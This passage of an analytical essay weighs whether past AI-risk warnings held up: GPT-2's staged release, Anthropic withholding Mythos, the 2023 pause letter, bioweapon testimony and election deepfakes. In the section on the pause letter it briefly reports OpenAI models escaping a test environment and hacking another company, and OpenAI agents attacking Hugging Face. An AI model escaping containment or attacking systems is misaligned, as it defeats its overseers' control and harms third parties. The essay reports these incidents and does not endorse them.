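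OpenAI was worried that text generators would make lies cheaper to produce in bulk, which the joke misses. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, explained the worry in *OpenAI's GPT-2*. Governments already paid thousands of people to write biased comments. A good enough text generator would let them do far more of this, and would let groups that could not afford thousands of writers do it too. The sarcasm of prominent researchers disappointed Lowe, who thought it would teach newcomers to dismiss the social effects of their work. But he wrote that it was "hard to say" whether GPT-2 itself deserved so much caution.

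The EFF raised more serious objections. It complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks without a rigorous assessment, and had withheld the model from independent researchers who could have made one. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", the computer security practice of keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it, because no manufacturer could fix people's tendency to believe convincing text. The EFF argued that secrecy would make matters worse, because powerful institutions would reproduce the model while the public did not know what it could do.

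Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made a similar case in *OpenAI*, an open letter in The Gradient that asked the lab to publish the model. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about Photoshop makes people doubt a picture of Vladimir Putin riding a bear, but knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. Zhang concluded that society should restrict access to destructive technologies and publicize deceptive ones as widely as possible. He also thought that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be dangerous. In OpenAI's showcase story about English-speaking unicorns, the animals have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. He judged that no malicious person could directly use any of the samples OpenAI had shown.

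Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. His main concern was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support for a cause. When somebody flooded a US regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, their nearly identical wording exposed them. A model like GPT-2 could word each comment differently. Zelikman thought that fake news didn't need to be consistent or convincing to spread, so mistakes like the one about the unicorns' horns didn't matter. Even he wrote that GPT-2 "probably won't break the internet", though, and he expected somebody to put a copy online within a few months.

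In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, was undecided about whether OpenAI should withhold the model. He estimated that another group could train the same model for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He thought withholding it would give the public at least a couple of months to prepare, but would do little to stop a foreign government, which could easily pay, and would keep the tool from people who might build defenses. Howard was sure that people would use the model maliciously, a stronger claim than any in OpenAI's post.

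The two sides disagreed about how much cheaper GPT-2 would make spam and propaganda, and whether secrecy would help. None of these writers expected GPT-2 to cause a catastrophe.

### The staged release

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it adopted what it called staged release, which means publishing progressively larger versions of a model and watching for misuse before each new one.

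| Month in 2019 | Version published | OpenAI's position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Withheld three larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Believed that many groups could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | Had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

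(OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Between release steps, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the larger versions. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news stories that GPT-2 wrote and a person then selected. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that 72% of one group found the stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The lab said such results made it more cautious.

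In a later Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that the small final increase made it more willing to publish the full model. Other organizations had by then released larger models, and OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

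Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies also tested what extremists could do with GPT-2. They trained it further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and it produced propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI built a detector that recognized the full model's text about 95% of the time, but had estimated in August that a detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy in real use. These tests showed that people could misuse GPT-2 in some of the ways OpenAI had feared, but not whether anyone was doing so.

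### What OpenAI's monitoring found

OpenAI had looked for misuse by watching websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organized disinformation and hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), the lab's report on the release process, sorted people who might misuse GPT-2 into three groups by skill.

Some of the least skilled actors, hobbyists and trolls, discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The report attributed it to media attention to the February announcement, which would mean that OpenAI's warning briefly drew interest to the misuse it was meant to prevent.

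The middle group of potential attackers could program well enough to build a spam tool. People had connected GPT-2 to Discord and Reddit, which many malicious groups used, but OpenAI saw minimal immediate risk of anyone turning these integrations into a complete malicious product. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for doing so.

The most skilled group was governments and other well-funded organizations with long-term aims. Solaiman and colleagues thought this group was the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, but acknowledged that it was very hard to observe. They also knew that several governments had experimented with language models, so they concluded only that the threat from less skilled people was "not as immediate as we previously thought".

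A calculation with invented numbers shows why they were right to limit the conclusion this way. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that trolls and spammers are misusing GPT-2, and that monitors would notice such misuse 80% of the time and never report misuse that isn't happening. If the monitors find nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.2, and the reader's estimate should fall from 50% to 17%. If the monitors would notice misuse by an intelligence service only 10% of the time, the ratio is 0.9, and an estimate of 50% should fall only to 47%.

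### Which quiet months tested the warning

People who cite GPT-2 as a failed warning often confuse the periods before and after OpenAI published the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the day it published that model, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The finding therefore covers the nine months in which most people could not get the model. If the warning was that publishing it would lead to misuse, little misuse would be expected before publication whether the warning was right or wrong.

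The lack of visible spam operations in those few months was still modest evidence that the full model would not cause a flood of them, because by the autumn a spammer who wanted something like GPT-2 could have had it. The 774-million-parameter version was public from August, and its text was almost as credible as the full model's. Students had also replicated GPT-2 independently. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

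The same replications make the record less informative about governments, because an organization with $100,000 and a few engineers could train its own model privately and would have no reason to discuss it on a public forum.

The real test of OpenAI's warning began in November 2019, when anyone could download the full model for free. If GPT-2 was enough to make mass deception cheap and easy, large-scale misuse should have followed within a year or two. Clark, who had been responsible for explaining the original decision to the press and Congress, published his own assessment five years later.

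### Clark's verdict in 2024

By 2024, Clark had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. In issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he asked whether the misuses on the 2019 list had come about. "Absolutely", he answered, but mostly with "significantly better AI systems that came out far later". He also wrote that the harms had been less serious than he and his colleagues expected. People were using AI for all the listed purposes, but "the internet still has integrity". He thought the most disruptive use was one OpenAI hadn't listed, the mass production of low-grade content to make money.

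Clark had an interest in defending the warning, so his admissions that it was wrong about timing and severity are more convincing than his claim that everything on the list came true. He gives no examples to support that claim.

He attributes the error in timing to a failure of imagination. OpenAI's staff had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with GPT-2, but very few organizations had comparable skills. Misuse became common only after products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. In the 2019 report, Solaiman and colleagues had written that a simple public interface could let unskilled people misuse language models, and called this a substantial threat whose timing was hard to predict. That forecast has held up better than the original post because it specified what would have to change first.

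Clark also thinks the decision backfired. He suspects that withholding GPT-2 led more people to copy it, because some of them wanted to prove the lab wrong. He doubts that holding the model back could have achieved much in the long run anyway. By his rough estimate, training GPT-2 cost $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later.

Clark concluded that people who understand a technology can often foresee what others will do with it but have a poor record of predicting when it will happen, how widely and how severely. He wrote that the group should have run an experiment for each misuse on its list, as it did for fake news. The experience made him warier of basing strict policies, including licenses for AI developers and a worldwide halt to development, on confident predictions. He still supported the 2019 post's request that governments measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

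A later example fits his account of AI misuse as a nuisance. In spring 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, recalled that his team had been receiving AI-generated security reports that were "obviously wrong or low quality". The Decoder quotes him as saying, "It was kind of funny. It didn't really worry us." The quality of the reports had suddenly changed about a month before he spoke.

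OpenAI's 2019 warning was wrong about GPT-2, or at least badly exaggerated, but largely right about the kinds of harm large language models could do. OpenAI's defenders can't judge it only as a warning about large language models in general, because the lab used it to justify withholding one particular model. Stronger models later helped spammers, which is evidence of OpenAI's foresight but not much of a reason to have kept GPT-2 from the public in 2019.

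### The comparison with Claude Mythos in 2026

After GPT-2, AI companies mostly stopped withholding models and instead released them after testing them and adding safeguards. Anthropic broke with this practice on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* described this as the first such decision by a major developer since GPT-2. Within hours, the Hacker News user surprisetalk posted a 2019 *Slate* article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release* (2026). One commenter found claims of this kind funny in hindsight and was tired of hearing them.

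Anthropic's stated reason was a "large increase in capabilities", according to the model's system card (the technical document that accompanies a release), as quoted in Trent's *Anthropic's Mythos*. The company was worried about Mythos's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. It reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. In a test on weaknesses in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organizations and more than 40 others so they could find and repair weaknesses first.

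This was much better evidence than OpenAI had offered in 2019. Most of the figures came from Anthropic, but Kroah-Hartman and others outside the company had noticed the same trend. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, wrote that he was spending hours a day on AI-generated vulnerability reports. The developer Simon Willison thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was "a great way to build buzz", but he expected the caution to be warranted this time.

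Entrepreneur's *Anthropic warns its new AI too dangerous* reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it used safety warnings to gain an advantage. Perry Metzger, chairman of the policy group Alliance for the Future, said the warning had made the hype spread "like wildfire".

On June 9, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that "the world has not ended" and that Mythos was suddenly no longer too dangerous. He pointed out that Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who helped write the GPT-2 post, had all moved to Anthropic. In his view, they had been repeating the same routine of "Scare, hype, release" for seven years.

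Marcus's first observation has the same weakness as the argument from the quiet months of 2019. Only selected organizations could use Mythos during those two months, so a wave of attacks by the public was unlikely whether or not the model was dangerous. Anthropic had also warned about attacks on software, not the end of the world.

Anthropic's release in June doesn't prove that its caution in April was insincere, either. It had said then that it planned to make models of this class widely available once it had developed safeguards. It later released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards added. A second model, Claude Mythos 5, went only to vetted partners who already had access to the preview, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, eventually published the same model it had withheld, and anyone could download and modify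 it.

Marcus's argument about incentives is stronger. He notes that Anthropic's valuation rose after the April announcement, and Fortune reports that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the June release. A warning that brings publicity and investment deserves extra scrutiny, but it would deserve that even if an attack had followed. Events could begin to test Anthropic's warning only after the public gained access on June 9, and even then they would mainly test how well the safeguards worked.

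## The 2023 pause letter: a call for delay without a date for disaster

In one respect, the pause letter is a better test case for critics than GPT-2. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and that precaution might partly explain why the following months were quiet. The AI laboratories never agreed to a pause in 2023, so a pause can't explain the absence of a catastrophe.

The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. According to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI-focused organizations. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. Most of them had no part in drafting the letter, so they may not have believed everything it claims.

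### What the letter claims

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023, contains four kinds of statement, and events can test only some of them.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Nothing, because a request is neither true nor false |
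| Description | Laboratories are racing to build systems that nobody can understand, predict or reliably control | Evidence that there is no race, or that the makers do understand and control their systems |
| Question | "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" | Nothing, although the question assumes that the risk exists |
| Prediction | AI "will cause" dramatic economic and political disruptions | Only a very long wait, because the prediction has no date |

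The letter's most frightening passages are questions, including whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Anyone who asks this believes that such minds are possible, but "eventually" could mean 2030 or 2130. The institute hedged its other statements about extreme danger in the same way, writing that AI systems that compete with human intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity".

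The letter's only unqualified prediction of harm comes near the end, in a list of policies. The institute asked for well-funded institutions to cope with the disruptions that AI would cause, "especially to democracy". Such disruption could be very serious without being a catastrophe.

OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased computing power. The institute replied in the letter, "That point is now." It wanted precautions to begin immediately, but gave no date for the harm they were meant to prevent.

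### Why six months

Shapiro, writing as daveshap, wrongly said that the pause campaigners had claimed six months would be enough to study AI safety and avert disaster. The letter called for a pause of "at least" six months and did not say this would be enough. It proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a pause if companies could not arrange one quickly.

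Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute said in its answers to common questions that it mainly hoped the competing companies would use the pause to coordinate. It also wanted new regulators, audits and liability rules, but expected those to take longer than six months. It told people who feared other countries would overtake the United States that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

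Six months was the proposed length of the pause, not a prediction of when harm would occur. If engineers ask a builder to stop work for six months while they inspect the foundations, they are not predicting that the building will fall down in that time. They do think it might be unsafe to continue, though, and critics can fairly read the same worry into a letter that demands an immediate halt to the next generation of models.

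### What signatories expected

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a course paper by two MIT students that was not peer reviewed, examines why early signatories signed the letter. The students emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 of the signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter raise. One signatory, the Rice University computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and may not be typical, but it shows that people who signed the letter were not necessarily predicting catastrophe.

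Some of those interviewed were much more worried. James Koppel thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that even a 1% chance that powerful AI would wipe out humanity was reason enough not to build it.

The best-known signatories disagreed about the technology, but they too had little hope of a pause. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the institute, told Semafor six months after the letter, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). He had wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down.

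Tegmark thought it "quite likely that we're very close" to very powerful AI, and he cited a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that AGI would arrive in 2026 and superintelligence within a year after that. But he also said he did not know when it would happen, and compared the companies to drivers speeding toward a cliff in thick fog. If AGI comes later than 2026, the forecast he cited was wrong, but the delay would only postpone the danger he described, not disprove it.

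Marcus, by contrast, thought that current AI was "pretty dumb in many respects". He worried that society trusted unreliable systems too much, and that people would use them for disinformation and cybercrime. By September 2023, he mildly regretted signing because people kept misreading the letter as hype or as a call to ban all AI research. Marcus's *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* also pointed out that GPT-5 was essentially the only system the letter would have paused. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so for six months. Marcus guessed that early tests had disappointed OpenAI. If Altman's statement was accurate, OpenAI did roughly what the letter asked, for its own reasons, but there was no agreed or verified pause across the industry.

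Bengio called the hope of persuading the technology giants to slow down "slim". In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he denied that the letter predicted that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, an idea he called technically wrong. He was more worried about what malicious or careless people could do with such tools and their successors "in the coming years". He wrote that he probably would not have signed the letter a year earlier, before the unexpected acceleration in AI.

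Elon Musk was the most optimistic of the four about the likely outcome. According to *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023), he told a conference in France in June 2023 that he had wanted to state his view for the record. He thought AI would most likely turn out well, but that a catastrophe was possible if people were careless with AGI.

None of these four statements contains a date for a catastrophe. Yudkowsky did expect extinction if development continued, but he refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. His views are therefore a poor guide for critics trying to explain what the letter meant.

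### Later statements

*As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) collected statements from prominent signatories six months after the letter. The historian Yuval Noah Harari came closest to giving a timeframe, writing that without action, "within a few years we might lose control of our planet". Three years later, that has not happened. This counts somewhat against him, although he said only that it might happen, and "a few years" could mean more than three. Other signatories judged the letter by the attention it had received. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said he had signed to make experts' growing fears known and called the public response "mindblowing".

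In *The Pause Letter*, the institute's statement for the first anniversary, executive director Anthony Aguirre (2024) listed the dangers as misinformation, mass automation, biological and chemical terrorism and the concentration of power, again without dates. He complained that AI companies had sped up instead of pausing, and argued that the time to brake is before "the front wheels are already over a cliff edge". That is a reasonable argument for precaution, but it applies equally well after any number of years without a catastrophe. Aguirre did not say what evidence would persuade him that the danger was further away than he had thought.

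In September 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that more than 134,000 people have signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The ban has no fixed length, unlike the pause of at least six months that the institute's 2023 letter called for.

Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that by the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 AI company employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a letter asking the US government to support international tools for pacing AI development. Unlike the 2023 letter, it did not ask any company to slow down yet. One policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

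Amodei went further on September 12, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes him as saying he had become convinced of this "over the last few months". Musk replied that "Dario is right" and, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026), said he had been "sounding the alarm on AI for a long time".

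Altman and Amodei both declined to sign the letter in 2023, and their later change of mind is weak evidence that the letter was right. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* gives Amodei's two main reasons as AI's growing ability to improve itself and a recent attack by OpenAI's agents on the website Hugging Face. Both reasons concern the systems of 2026, so someone could accept them and still think that a pause in 2023 would have come too early.

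### The strongest case against the letter

On June 7, 2026, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* observed that AI had grown in use and capability for three years, "yet humans are still around". Critics can turn this remark into a careful argument that the world did not need the pause to avoid a catastrophe in those years, because companies trained systems far more capable than GPT-4 without it and no catastrophe followed.

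The gap in capability is large. On the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI systems, GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scores 167. Another organization, METR, tests how long a task AI systems can complete. In its January 2026 table, GPT-4 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated that length at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tests can reliably measure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

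The critics' argument is sound, and defenders of the letter should accept its narrow conclusion. A driver who gets home safely without a seat belt did not need one on that trip, but a safe arrival doesn't show how dangerous the trip was. To judge how dangerous the years since the letter have been, we would have to compare the record with what people expected beforehand.

There is also less evidence about the strongest systems. The best score on Epoch's index took 29 months to rise by about 24 points, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and then only 13 months to rise by another 17. Most of the period without a catastrophe is therefore evidence about systems much closer to GPT-4 than to Astra, which has been in use only since September.

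### How the letter's claims have fared

The description of a race has held up well. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an emerging consensus among AI leaders that progress might soon have to slow, but that no laboratory could slow down alone without losing ground. In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more bluntly that "we can't pause" because China would not. The institute's description of the race as "out-of-control" is more debatable, because governments and companies have taken some steps to manage it. By the letter's first anniversary, the European Parliament had passed the EU AI Act and the White House had ordered developers to share the results of safety tests. Aguirre welcomed these steps but still considered the most powerful systems largely ungoverned.

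The institute also wrote that AI was "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". This was a bold claim about GPT-4, and even Marcus, a signatory, thought the technology far too unreliable to justify the excitement. The claim is much easier to defend with the systems of 2026.

People still dispute the claim that nobody can understand, predict or reliably control these systems. Shapiro wrote in 2025 that AI was "highly corrigible", meaning it readily accepts correction, and that he had found it easy to give a model whatever values he wanted. In July 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. That failure shows that control was not reliable, but not that the systems are generally beyond control. The employees' letter made a weaker claim than the institute's. It warned of "a real risk" that AI would outrun "our ability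 to understand or control" it, which suggests that the signatories thought people still had some of that ability.

The predicted disruptions have been hard to see so far, at least in employment. The Internet Governance Project pointed to US unemployment of 4.3% and three months of strong job growth. Those figures are good evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by mid-2026, but the letter gave no such date, and job figures don't bear on its prediction about democracy.

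The institute's most doubtful claim was that society could pause AI as it had paused other dangerous technologies, including human cloning. "We can do so here," it wrote. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about AI, objected in 2023 that the research would happen in China instead. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the pause a collective action problem. The Internet Governance Project has argued that every government and company would have a strong incentive to cheat, and that nobody could force a powerful country to comply. Events so far have favored these skeptics, without showing that a pause is impossible. Anyone who now proposes one has to explain why companies and governments would behave differently than they did in 2023.

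The years without a catastrophe count heavily against the belief that systems just beyond GPT-4 would cause one, but they hardly affect the view that such systems had a 1% chance of doing so, the level of risk that Koppel considered unacceptable. The letter makes neither claim. However, the institute set the threshold for a pause at GPT-4, which was too early if the only reason to pause was to prevent a catastrophe within three years.

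The institute argued instead that a pause would gain time to write safety rules before companies needed them. We cannot infer from three years without a catastrophe whether six months of that work in 2023 would have been useful in 2026. Those years also do not settle the letter's central principle, that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident they can manage its risks. Even if everyone knew that the chance of extinction was exactly 1%, Koppel would refuse it and others might accept it for the benefits.

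## Warnings whose dates have passed

The pause letter gave no date for a disaster, so no missed date can refute it. Other people named a period, and some of those periods have ended. To grade such a warning fairly, a reader should write down its exact terms before checking what happened, and ask whether anyone would have noticed the harm if it had occurred. Most of the gravest warnings cover periods that haven't ended, so those that can be graded now tend to concern more specific harms.

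### Amodei on biological weapons

In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might soon help people carry out biological attacks. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) explained that some of the necessary steps take expertise that nobody can get from Google or a textbook. Anthropic had studied the problem for six months with biosecurity experts and found that existing models could supply some of this expertise, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend by two to three years, to July 2026 at the latest, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that AI would become able to "fill in all the missing pieces" unless suitable guardrails stood in the way. He gave no probability and offered senators the details only in private, so outsiders could not check his reasoning.

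*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) shows that Amodei left out the condition when he summarized his testimony aloud, and spoke instead of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large scale biological attacks". The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, shortened the timeline when he said that witnesses expected it to be "two years before we see some of the biological most severe dangers". Reuters was more careful, reporting that Amodei had called this a "medium-term" risk and had said AI could not yet help build such a weapon.

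Amodei said at the hearing that there was a substantial risk that models would gain the ability. He did not say that they were certain to gain it or predict that attacks would follow, though a listener could have taken either claim from the hearing.

Nobody has publicly reported a large-scale biological attack carried out with AI. That would be strong evidence against a claim that an attack was likely by July 2026, but it is only weak evidence against Amodei's warning. Even a reader who was 50% confident in the warning, and took it to imply a 5% chance of an attack by then, should still be about 49% confident. Developers also put some guardrails in place, so the condition he stated was at most partly met.

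The ability itself is a better test, because people can measure it without waiting for an attack. Anthropic has come close to saying that its models have this ability. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons, though it had not established that the model would. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel weapons.

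These decisions only partly support the warning. A company may be unable to rule something out because its tests are weak rather than because its model is strong. Anthropic was also, in effect, judging a warning by its own chief executive.

### The laboratory trial

The best public evidence on novices comes from a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. A randomly chosen 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff judging the results did not know who had used AI.

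The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial came fairly close to the situation without guardrails that Amodei had warned about.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes in either group, the difference means little. Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would make AI a hindrance, to 2.62. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and between the second week and the eighth, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping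 them.

How much this should change a reader's mind depends on how large an effect the trial could have detected. The researchers calculated that it had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of completing the core sequence, but only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. If a reader starts out thinking that a tripling and no effect are equally likely, the trial's finding of no significant difference should lower their belief in the tripling from 50% to about 22%. If they start out evenly split between a doubling and no effect, their belief in the doubling should fall only to about 40%.

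The trial is good evidence that the models of summer 2025 had not filled in "all the missing pieces" for novices. But it took place just as Amodei's two-to-three-year window was opening, and no comparable public trial has tested the much stronger models of 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and users' skill will all improve. However, the trial made the work easier than it would be in reality, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

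Amodei had also warned about people with more skill than complete beginners. A trained biologist may gain more from a model than a novice does, because the biologist can recognize its mistakes and ask better questions. On the evidence so far, Amodei was probably too early about unskilled people but may have been right about skilled ones.

### AI fakes and the 2024 elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) named misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years. Almost three billion people were due to vote in the coming elections, and it quoted the Forum's annual risk report, which said that misinformation and disinformation "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies". It added that generative AI magnified the danger. The two-year period ended in January 2026.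 The Forum gave no condition or probability for its warning.

The Forum's ranking does not give the missing probability. IISD's *Misinformation, Polarization Among Top Short-term Risks* reports that the ranking came from a survey in which 1,490 experts assessed how severe each risk would be, and a severe risk can still be unlikely. The Forum's warning also covers all false information, including what people make without AI. The same experts ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 29th over two years but sixth over ten.

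Others were blunter. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper that looks back at the 2024 elections, quotes one warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and another that anybody who wasn't worried wasn't paying attention. At the Senate hearing where Amodei testified, Stuart Russell was asked about threats to the 2024 vote. He said AI could write a disinformation campaign tailored to one particular person, and that "we can do that for a million people before lunch". Russell was describing what the technology could do, not predicting that anyone would swing an election with it.

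Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have since examined all 78 cases in a worldwide database kept by the magazine *Wired*. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, their report for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive. For example, one candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that in each of the 39 deceptive cases, which included four financial scams, a similar fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which counted seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, as AI-made fakes in the US election.

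The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted cases of AI-made material that spread widely during elections. Its totals were 16 in the British general election and 11 in the French and European ones, according to Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation*. The US campaign produced far more, though the volume was "still relatively moderate", according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee that there was no conclusive evidence that AI-made falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result that year. His two main reasons were that there was little of this material compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed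 it often already agreed with it.

Critics can fairly object that these studies count only what somebody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their database may have many gaps, and mention another list with 133 entries. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes that false stories also circulate on encrypted services such as WhatsApp, where outsiders cannot easily see them. It adds that the extent of foreign interference in the 2016 US election became clear only years later. Stockwell himself called for better access to the platforms' data, according to UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024).

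A second objection is that AI can harm an election without changing its result. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* quotes Schiff, a researcher who thinks deepfakes were quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties and cementing false beliefs about candidates. Stockwell found that some voters could no longer tell whether election material was real. He also describes a British candidate who received abuse after a false rumor that he was an AI invention. Stockwell blamed that rumor partly on exaggerated talk about AI and elections, so the warnings may also have done some harm.

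People also disagree about why there were so few damaging fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the cost of making a lie was never the main obstacle, because the liar still has to reach an audience and find people who want to believe it. But AI can make fakes much cheaper. The best-known fake of the year was a robocall in which President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote. PolitiFact reports that the magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody tried a similar fake on that scale again. That fits the explanation in *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which found that political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, to reduce the risk of legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If fear of punishment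 kept the number of fakes down, the record is weaker evidence of what AI could do in a country where nobody enforces such rules.

Some researchers had expected AI to have little effect on that year's elections. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. If professional campaigns with billions of dollars can barely change votes, large numbers of anonymous fakes were unlikely to do much better. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued before the elections that AI would not cause a wave of effective misinformation. They deserve credit for predicting this in advance, although the prediction also gave them a stake in the result.

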